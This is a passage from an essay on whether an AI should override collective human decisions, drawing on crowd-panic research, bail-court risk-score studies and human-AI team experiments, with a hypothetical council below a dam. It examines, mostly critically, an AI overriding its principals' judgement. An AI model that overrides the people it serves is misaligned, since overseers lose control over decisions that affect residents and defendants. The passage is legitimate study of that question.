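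The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) that the authorities had published too little about the attacker, which left a gap for misinformation to fill. It also said that nobody could determine whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder. The sequence of events gives some reason to doubt that it would have. Police announced on the first evening that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and said the next day that the name in circulation was wrong. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to publish his real name, but the riots continued for several more days. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, reported in 2025 that online content had helped the disorder to spread, but also pointed to other causes, including deprivation and declining trust in the police.

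The Southport riot is good evidence that a false belief can spread quickly and feed violence. It is weaker evidence that a whole community loses its judgement, because most residents did not riot, and many came out the next morning to clear the streets and rebuild the mosque's wall. It is also unclear what an AI could have overridden, since the rioters were not making a decision on other people's behalf. The closest thing to a collective decision was police and prosecutors' choice of what information to publish.

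### What survivors describe

Evidence from disasters mostly suggests that crowds do not panic. Drury and colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of eleven emergencies, including two sinking ships, the crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989 and the evacuation of a London tower on 11 September 2001. Twelve described a strong sense of unity with the strangers around them. The other nine did not, and one woman at a dangerously overcrowded beach party said the people around her had felt like "the enemy".

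The psychologists' explanation is that shared danger changes whom people think of as "us". Strangers who come to see themselves as one group can coordinate and look after one another, an ability that Drury and his colleagues call collective resilience. Ten of the twelve survivors who felt united reported seeing people help others, and so did seven of the nine who did not feel united. Those who felt united more often described order and calm (five of twelve, compared with two of nine) and people keeping to everyday rules (eight of twelve, compared with three of nine).

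With such small groups, these differences could easily be due to chance. Survivors who remember an event warmly may also report both more unity and more help, although the interviewers tried to limit this by asking about help first. Many of the volunteers were found through newspaper advertisements, and some were recalling events from decades earlier. People also like to present themselves well, which may be partly why 11 of the 21 said they had helped someone but only one admitted to a selfish act. That would not explain why even more of them, 17, described help among other people. As Drury and his co-authors acknowledge, interviews are better evidence of what survivors perceived and felt than of what happened.

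Eleven of the 21 also spoke of "mass panic". The researchers treat this as a stock phrase for fear, because everyone who used it also described people helping one another. But both descriptions could be true if some people panicked while others helped.

Survivor accounts and virtual reality experiments have different weaknesses. The University of Sussex reports that accounts from more than 90 survivors of the 2005 London bombings described no mass panic and little selfishness. According to UK Data Service's *Effects of Social Identity in Responses to Emergency Mass Evacuations, 2004-2007*, the researchers interviewed 12 people in person and 11 by email and also used newspaper reports, so most of the accounts probably came from the press. In *Cooperation versus competition in a mass emergency evacuation*, Drury, Cocking and colleagues avoided relying on memory by having people escape from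 a burning underground station in virtual reality. The shared threat strengthened participants' identification with the crowd, but they knew the fire could not burn them.

Drury led all of this research, so the findings are not fully independent. The sociologist Lee Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, reached a similar conclusion from other evidence, including five decades of fieldwork by the Disaster Research Center in the United States. Its co-founder, E. L. Quarantelli, told him that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. Clarke concedes that some cases of uncontrolled flight are real, and that there are no statistics showing that panic is rare because nobody has surveyed all disasters. His conclusion also depends partly on his definition, which counts flight as panic only if the fear is excessive and the action unwise. This excludes people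 who ran from the falling towers in New York.

Research on the pandemic often uses the word "panic" more loosely. *Factors Influencing Public Panic During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 89 per cent of respondents believed someone around them had panicked. That is evidence that many people were anxious, or at least believed others were, but not that people trampled one another.

### Calm people can still be wrong

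Most of these studies are about whether people were selfish or disorderly, but the argument for overriding human judgement depends on whether people judged the danger correctly. People can stay orderly and still misjudge it. In 1977, a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Clarke describes how guests at first queued calmly at two side exits, and argues that more would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

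Drury, Reicher and Stott (2020), in *COVID-19 in context*, list three main reasons for avoidable deaths in emergencies: mismanagement, systemic problems such as the flammable cladding on Grenfell Tower in London, and underreaction. Some people in the World Trade Center in 2001, for example, took time to shut down their computers before leaving. The official investigation of the Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire of 1942, which killed 492 people, blamed locked doors, exits that were hard to find and a jammed revolving door, although psychology textbooks used to blame panic for most of the deaths.

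People do misjudge danger, but they often underestimate it, while the case for overriding them is based on the assumption that they overestimate it. An AI built to calm an overanxious council would make matters worse on a night when the council was too relaxed. People can also overestimate danger. In 2017, after several terrorist attacks in London, hundreds of people in Oxford Street fled from a harmless noise. Drury, Reicher and Stott argue that it is reasonable to assume nothing is wrong when emergencies are rare, and that people become more ready to flee when there have been recent attacks. After three days of rain and a riot, the town's residents may well be more like the Oxford Street crowd. But nobody has measured how far they would overestimate the danger, so a designer would not know how much to correct for.

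According to Drury, Reicher and Stott, crowds are more likely to push and trample when exits are narrow and unfamiliar and when people act as individuals instead of as a group. This can happen without anyone panicking. If everyone takes turns, everyone may get out, but once a few people push, those who wait risk being left behind. Everyone then has a reason to push, and the exit jams. Giving each person a better estimate of the danger would not solve this, but wider exits and clear directions would, without overriding anyone's judgement.

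### Riots and online rumours are different

Findings about disasters may not apply to riots, in which people usually face an opponent rather than a danger that threatens everyone. The theory of shared identity comes partly from research on conflict between crowds and police, which found that individuals unite when they feel that another group is treating them all alike. Rioters may therefore be as loyal to one another as disaster survivors are, and that loyalty may make them more dangerous.

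*Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) cites evidence that police who expect a "mad mob" tend to use force against peaceful people, which angers the crowd and produces the disorder the police expected. This explains some riots better than it explains the attack on the Southport mosque, where the crowd already had an enemy because of a rumour.

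How people behaved on a sinking ship is poor evidence of how carefully they check messages online. Someone who forwards a message about a cracked dam may be miles away and loses little if it is false. In the example town, residents might share blankets with strangers and still believe a false report that looters hold the bridge.

### Officials can err by expecting panic

An official who expects panic may withhold information people need. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, company representatives understated its seriousness to limit panic. Some building managers use code words so the public will not know there is a fire. Drury, Novelli and Stott write that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, exaggerated beliefs about looting served to justify a military response instead of a humanitarian one. At Hillsborough, the authorities' preoccupation with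 hooliganism led them to neglect safety, and police let fans into an area that was already overcrowded.

Officials also underreact. Drury, Reicher and Stott note that the British government did not raise its Covid-19 risk level to "high" until 12 March 2020, about two weeks after the first documented transmission within the country. They say the government delayed stricter measures partly because it assumed people would soon tire of them, although the great majority went on to comply. Even *The manifestation and causes of public panic*, which treats panic in China in early 2020 as real, notes that the government there was slow to provide accurate information.

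Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in the United Kingdom to find out how common these beliefs are. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is neutral. The table gives average scores.

| Belief or recommendation | Police | Civilian safety staff | Football stewards | General public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
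| The authorities are immune to panic | 4.65 | 4.49 | 5.11 | 5.25 | 4.56 |
| People in crowds cooperate | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
| Experts should have exclusive control | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.70 |

Stewards and the public believed that crowds panic, whereas police and safety staff were neutral. Every group, on average, opposed restricting information, but people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict it. This belief accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in support for restricting information, and belief in civil disorder accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in support for coercion.

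These are correlations between opinions, so they do not show what anyone would do in an emergency. The survey also counts agreement that "false rumors spread easily through a crowd" as belief in a myth, although Southport suggests that the statement is sometimes true. Officials can have other reasons for silence, such as an unconfirmed report or an upcoming trial.

### How an AI could inherit the fear of panic

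A language model could pick up the mistaken belief in mass panic from human writing, since news reports, official documents and fiction often use "panic" to explain deaths that had other causes. If half of a small group of survivors described events as panic even though they also saw people helping one another, a model trained on such accounts may learn to expect panic. This is an inference, because the researchers studied people, not AI systems. A model might also learn from the disaster research and advise officials to tell the public more.

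Instructions could have the same effect even if the AI's forecasts are excellent. If, as before, wrongly staying is 20 times as harmful as wrongly evacuating, people should leave when the chance of the dam failing exceeds 4.8 per cent. Suppose the officials who set up the AI expect a stampede and therefore enter four times the true harm for a needless evacuation. If f is the chance of failure, the AI will then recommend leaving only when 20f is greater than 4(1 − f), which means when f exceeds 16.7 per cent. On a night when the chance is 10 per cent, it will advise people below the dam to stay when they should go. Testing the AI's forecasts would not reveal the error, which is in the harm the officials assigned to evacuating.

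The council might make the same mistake, since the public in the survey believed in mass panic more strongly than the police did. But councillors can argue about how residents will behave, and some of them know the residents. If the AI can override the council, one official's assumption about panic could decide the matter.

### What reviewers conclude about AI in crises

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by a group of European science academies for the European Commission, concludes that AI works best on well-defined tasks with plenty of data, such as forecasting floods, monitoring wildfires and finding damage in satellite images. AI weather models have outperformed the best conventional ones on some forecasts. These strengths partly suit the dam example, but SAPEA warns that a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail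 in another, where the terrain, sensors and records differ.

The review finds AI less suited to situations that are new or depend on local knowledge. Severe crises are rare, so there may be few examples to learn from, and climate change makes old records a poorer guide. Some models also still give high-confidence predictions when conditions move outside their training data. SAPEA recommends combining AI with conventional forecasting models, because each may catch errors that the other misses. In the town, that could mean running a standard engineering model of the reservoir alongside the AI, which costs little and doesn't override anyone's judgement.

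Judging which residents are most vulnerable is harder than forecasting water levels, because there is no agreed fact to check the answer against. SAPEA describes a study of districts in Burkina Faso that compared an established index of social vulnerability with a method that derived its rankings from patterns in the data. Both used the same data, but many of the districts that one ranked as most vulnerable were among the least vulnerable in the other's ranking. An AI's decision about whom to evacuate first would therefore depend on which method it used, and the data cannot show which method is right.

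SAPEA also advises against leaving moral trade-offs to AI, partly because it doubts that an AI has a mandate to make such decisions. This advice is more a position than a finding, since the working group states at the outset that AI should support human judgement and not replace it. Its remarks on language models draw mostly on general research because there were few studies of their use in crises. The models have also improved since. SAPEA found no evidence yet on how much control people should keep over AI in different crisis tasks, but it cites research showing that giving more tasks to a machine can reduce performance, because people lose track of the situation and coordinate less well.

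## Field studies of judges and risk scores in bail courts

Researchers can test whether a machine judges better than the people in charge far more easily in bail courts than in disasters, which are too rare and too unlike one another to provide a good test. Bail judges decide thousands of similar cases, often with an algorithm's recommendation in front of them, and court records later show which released defendants missed court or were arrested again.

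In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until the case is over, and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return, attach conditions such as drug treatment, demand a deposit (cash bail) or order the person to stay in jail. The decision takes minutes. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) counts nearly five million jailed defendants a year, whom the law presumes innocent. Detention costs them about $30,000 each in lost earnings and benefits, according to earlier work that Arnold, Dobbie and Yang cite in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. The judge decides on the community's behalf, so this is a collective decision in the sense used here. But the judge decides alone, without a vote in which one person's mistake could cancel another's.

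To help with the decision, many courts use a risk score, a number computed from a person's record that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a missed court date. A prominent one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for failing to appear in court, another for a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. A separate set of rules, which each jurisdiction adapts to its own policies, turns the scores into a recommendation.

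These are simple tools by the standards of modern AI. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and report that six pretrial instruments scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. This means that, given one defendant who will get into trouble and one who will not, the instruments rank them correctly 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A more advanced system might do better, but studies disagree on whether machine learning beats older methods here, perhaps because the records contain so few facts about each person.

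### Nobody sees what a detained person would have done

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them get into trouble. A risk score would also have released 80, including 70 whom the judge released, and 10 of those 70 got into trouble. The judge jailed the other 10 defendants the score would have released. The score's choices would therefore have led to 10 people getting into trouble if none of the jailed defendants had done so, and 20 if all of them had. Court records alone are not enough to tell whether the score is much better than the judge or clearly worse.

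Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes they can observe. The judge may have jailed the ten defendants for a reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police report, so they might have behaved differently from released defendants with the same score.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round the problem by using differences between judges in New York City. Lenient and strict judges there see similar defendants because cases reach them more or less by chance. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes are on record, and had a machine-learning model choose which of them to jail until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. From this and a city-wide simulation, they estimated that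 the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without more missed dates.

These are large gains, but they come from comparing judges who worked without the model with a model that had not decided any real cases. The comparison leaves out the cases that matter for overriding, in which a person has seen the model's recommendation and rejected it.

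### When judges overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but can override them. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62.

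A judge may overrule the score because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of her defendants, they hypothetically release the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores and compare that group's misconduct rate with that of the people she actually released. Both groups are the same size, so any difference must come from whom the judge releases. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks people in the same order will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

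The comparison still needs an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers again use the fact that cases reach judges almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cutoff, one judge releases 80 per cent and 14 per cent of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90 per cent and 15 per cent do. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 16 per cent, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released all of them. The actual calculation uses many judges and many cutoffs, and it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judges. Without some such assumption, any jailed defendant might have behaved perfectly or offended, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

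With the extrapolation, the 2023 working paper finds that human overrides raise misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate, which is about 24 more cases for every thousand people released. About 90 per cent of the judges do worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent do better. Nearly 70 per cent make overrides that are no better than random. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 and 10 per cent figures in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. There they write that "most" judges' overrides are no better than random and give no figure for the average rise in misconduct, so the 2.4 points and the 70 per cent come from the working paper.

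The results held up when the researchers extrapolated in other ways, and when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. But ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the percentages are estimates that allow for luck in each judge's record. They are better evidence that judges differ a great deal than of exactly how many are good.

### What the best judges do differently

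The two groups of judges have similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. They override the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. However, the skilled judges are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information that judges have and the algorithm does not use. To test this, they built a second algorithm that predicts the judges' own release decisions from the recorded facts alone. It captures a judge's usual habits but not her departures from them in particular cases. The skilled judges did better than the model of themselves, so their departures were useful. The less skilled judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that their departures were mostly noise.

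*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a simple decision tree with a handful of cues accurately reproduced bail decisions in the UK. If a judge already follows a rough rule most of the time, replacing her with a better rule loses little, and only in unusual cases that she handles well.

The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers sometimes note in a defendant's report. They also demanded cash bail more often, while the skilled judges were more likely to require drug treatment or counselling. In a survey, the less skilled judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled ones placed more on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. Many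 of these facts could in principle go into a better algorithm, so the skilled judges' advantage may not be permanent.

The less skilled judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while out awaiting trial, they released fewer defendants, even though that case revealed almost nothing about the unrelated defendants who came next. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points two work periods later on the chart that NBER reproduces, while the skilled judges' rate stayed close to normal. The extra people the less skilled judges jailed were mostly low-risk, and misconduct among those they released did not detectably change.

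This is the best field evidence so far for the argument's first premise, that people err in the way claimed. A vivid example led trained officials to overestimate a danger, much as Kuran and Sunstein argue it does with the public, and they then treated other people more harshly. A council might react similarly after a riot. However, the bail judges erred towards alarm, while most of the disaster research describes people who reacted too little.

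Other studies of judges' biases vary in quality. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 magistrate judges a written injury case. Judges who first had to rule on a groundless motion claiming that the damages were below $75,000 awarded about 29 per cent less than the others. Because this was a controlled experiment, the irrelevant number very probably caused the difference. A more famous 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Hunger may have had little to do with this drop. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last in each session.

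If we take the mid-Atlantic results at face value, letting the algorithm decide every case would have prevented some misconduct without jailing more people, but it would also have excluded the judges who improve on its decisions. A court could let only skilled judges overrule the score, but it would have to identify them from long records of past decisions because their backgrounds reveal little about their skill. Angelova and colleagues suggest the milder remedy of teaching judges what the best of them look for and constraining only those who do not improve. Whether a defendant is owed a human decision even if the algorithm is more accurate is a separate question.

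### The trial in Dane County

The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were much less favourable to the algorithm. In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases as they arrived. The judge received a printout of the PSA scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

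Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* reports one hearing in which the PSA printout may have decided the outcome. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them for attacking his fiancée, had already missed a court date. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond, and the defence asked for release on a signed promise, known locally as a signature bond. The court commissioner conducting the hearing called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation to release him.

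In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. They treat the decision maker as a single "judge" and do not compare individuals, although the trial's reports refer to more than one commissioner. The study therefore cannot show whether Dane County had a few unusually good judges, as the mid-Atlantic city did.

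The selective-labels problem arises even in this trial. A false positive here is a defendant who had to post cash bail but would have committed no new crime if released on a signature bond, and nobody can count these defendants directly. But because printouts were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same share of defendants who would commit no new crime if released this way. Suppose that in every thousand cases, judges without the score release 600 of these defendants on signature bonds and judges with it release 610. Needless bail must then have fallen by 10 per thousand cases, whatever the total number of such defendants.

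Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score did not measurably change their misclassification rate, the share of wrong decisions of both kinds. Judges did agree with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it.

The trial never let the PSA decide alone, so its performance without a judge is harder to estimate. Useful evidence comes from cases in which the score recommended cash bail but the judge released the person anyway, because the person's later conduct was recorded. These made up 20.7 per cent of the cases without a printout, according to the 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Where the judge demanded bail and the score favoured release, nobody knows what the person would have done if released, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results. Even at the end of that range most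 favourable to the PSA, it would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge. The researchers found no clear difference between the PSA and the judge in how many people they would have released who then committed a crime.

The total error rate is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The PSA alone was clearly less accurate than the judge among non-white defendants, but for defendants as a whole the only clear finding is about needless bail. The data are also interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

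They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose bail or release. It too would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge in every group of defendants they examined. This is good evidence against letting Llama 3 make bail decisions with that prompt, but weak evidence about the models of 2026. The judge could also read the police officer's account, which Llama 3 was not given.

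The researchers also looked for a rule for when a judge should follow the PSA and when to ignore it. The best rule they found was to follow it only when the other scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, which covers few defendants. The guaranteed reduction in the misclassification rate was only 0.004. Shi and colleagues had the same trouble with a different task.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full 30-month trial after two years of follow-up. The score changed some decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. But the rate of new criminal activity was 28 per cent with the score and 27 per cent without it, a difference that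 could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

The interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), found that the type and amount of bail varied much less between cases when commissioners had the printout. This may matter to people who worry about noise, and defendants might reasonably value the consistency for its own sake. It did not make the decisions more accurate, though, and a court could also reduce variation with a plain written guideline.

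### Why the two studies disagree

The algorithms and courts differ. The mid-Atlantic city developed its score on its own defendants and updated it several times, and Angelova and colleagues found that it predicted about as well as a model like the one Kleinberg's team used. The PSA uses the same points everywhere. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, so Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA could not sort risk well there. A judge who hears from both lawyers may find it easy to improve on a score that sorts people poorly.

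A second difference is who decides how many people are released. Angelova's team has the algorithm release as many people as the judge does, while Ben-Michael's team evaluates the recommendation as issued, including the cutoff that officials chose. The same algorithm can therefore do better than the judge in one comparison and worse in the other. The invented figures below show this for 100 defendants, of whom 25 would be rearrested if released.

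| Who decides | Released without bail | Released and rearrested | Needless bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 75 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 75 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Same algorithm with a stricter cutoff | 60 | 10 | 25 | 35 |

At the judge's release rate, the algorithm makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it would look better than the judge under the method used in the mid-Atlantic study. With the stricter cutoff, it imposes far more needless bail and makes slightly more errors in total, so the judge would look better under the Dane County method. Part of the PSA's poor results may come from a harsh cutoff rather than poor predictions. A more lenient cutoff might have helped, but not by much if the scores barely separate risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County.

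Evidence from Utah supports the idea that whether the score or the judge is harsher depends on the local setting. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a similar trial of the PSA, in which judges decided from online files without a hearing. Judges demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7 per cent of cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1 per cent when they did. The PSA was usually more lenient than the judge in Utah but harsher in Dane County, so letting it decide would have greatly reduced cash bail in Utah and increased it in Dane County.

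The studies also differ in how they weigh errors. Angelova's team fixes the release rate, so it does not have to say how bad needless bail is compared with a new crime. Ben-Michael's team does, because the PSA and the judge release different numbers of people. They find that the judge is the better choice if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weighting they tried. In the invented example, the stricter algorithm beats the judge if needless bail is less than seven-eighths as bad as a new crime. People looking at the same table could therefore reasonably disagree about who should decide, depending on whether they worry more about crime or about jailing the innocent.

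The two studies contradict each other less than their summaries suggest. A well-fitted score can rank defendants better than most judges do, while an official recommendation based on a weaker score can be worse than the judge's own decision. To find out which applies, a court would have to test its own score and cutoff against the decisions of its own judges.

### Recommendations also shift the blame

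An algorithm that only advises can change a decision without improving anyone's estimate of the risk. Albright (2025) shows this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail whenever the predicted risk was low or moderate. The predictions stayed the same, so the recommendation should have made no difference if judges used the tool only to learn about risk.

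Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. Some of the rise may have occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which a few had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used the predictions in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though any judge could already see that they were safe.

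Her explanation is liability. Judges who release someone on their own initiative take all the blame if that person commits a crime, but if they followed an official recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, since judges might also follow a recommendation because they see it as an instruction from above.

Elections provide a second hint. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. An opponent can easily criticise a judge for releasing a high-risk defendant against advice.

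For the town below the dam, this blurs the difference between advice and an override. A councillor who follows a recommendation to stay can blame the AI system if people drown, while one who votes against it would have to defend her decision alone. A councillor may therefore go along with the system even when she thinks it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) reach a similar conclusion using a theoretical model in which people respond too strongly to recommendations, so a system can improve decisions by withholding some of them. The council could ask for only the forecast, but it would then lose any benefit of a well-chosen recommendation.

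Judges have often resisted risk scores in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the Kentucky results unless the form of the advice matters greatly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* examines another influence on judges, their concern that a score that misrepresents risk could damage the legitimacy of those who use it.

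### Is a rearrest a sign of a wrong decision?

All these comparisons need some measure of whether a decision was right, and most use a new arrest, a missed court date or both. But arrests depend on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. If two people commit the same offence, the one who lives in a heavily policed district is more likely to be arrested. An algorithm trained on arrests can predict them well partly because it has learned which districts are heavily policed. If so, it will seem to outperform a judge who correctly ignores differences in policing.

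Whether a release decision looks right can also depend on how long researchers follow the defendant. The man in the "close call" kept his court date two months after his release and had no new crimes on his record, so the decision looked right at that point. PBS Wisconsin reports that he broke his promise to the court in October. The information the commissioner had in May may have justified the release regardless of what the man did later.

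A risk score predicts what someone will do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Imai and colleagues, in their analysis of the Utah trial, divide defendants into four types. Some would stay out of trouble either way, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail would prevent a crime by a third type and would provoke one by a fourth, for example if the person lost a job because of time in jail. Bail reduces crime only for the third type, and a judge cannot use a high risk score to tell these people from those who would offend regardless.

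In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail would deter only about 5 per cent of defendants from misconduct. If that is right, bail decisions could not have prevented much crime, even with a perfect forecast of who would offend. Jailing people whom bail doesn't deter still does harm.

Judges may also have aims other than preventing misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law tells bail judges to consider only missed court dates and new crimes, so it is fair to evaluate their decisions by defendants' misconduct. At sentencing, a judge may also weigh punishment and mercy. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of risk scores in Virginia sentencing. Judges there gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but were often lenient with young defendants whose scores were high. They used the scores less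 over time, and the promised gains in public safety did not appear.

Youth predicts reoffending, so judged by rearrest alone, the Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants was a mistake. But many people think young defendants deserve a second chance because of their age. An AI that overrode the judges would have sent more of these defendants to prison for longer, and accurate forecasts of reoffending could not show that the longer sentences were better.

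## Experiments on following AI and on correcting groups without overriding them

Court records show what judges do with a machine's recommendation, but often not whether the recommendation was right. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can deliberately give wrong advice to see who follows it. Experiments are therefore the best evidence on the third premise of the argument for overriding, that no milder remedy would work. If people used an AI's advice well, or if an AI could help a group see its own mistake, nobody would need to overrule them.

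### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

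On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Giving the whole task to the better of the two would therefore have improved the average result further.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

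The hotel result is what we would expect if people followed the AI on a random 78 per cent of reviews and used their own judgement on the rest (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 = 69). Following the AI at random could not have raised the bird score above 81 per cent, so those participants must have had some idea of when to trust it. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on themselves. If so, people use advice worst on the tasks where they most need it. A council that knows little about dams would probably use advice more like the participants judging hotel reviews than those identifying birds.

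This gives some support to overriding, but less than it may seem. Advice alone raised accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 points, and letting the AI decide would have added only four more. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the researchers pick the better party after seeing the scores, and part of that party's lead may be luck. The results also varied widely between experiments.

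In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, both reviews found the same pattern, with different technology and mostly different studies.

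Dividing the work may be better than having a person approve or reject a machine's complete answer. In the town, for example, the AI could forecast the water level while the council decides how much danger is acceptable and who will need help to leave. In the 2026 data, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the task. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review found only three experiments that fixed the division in advance, too few to show a clear benefit.

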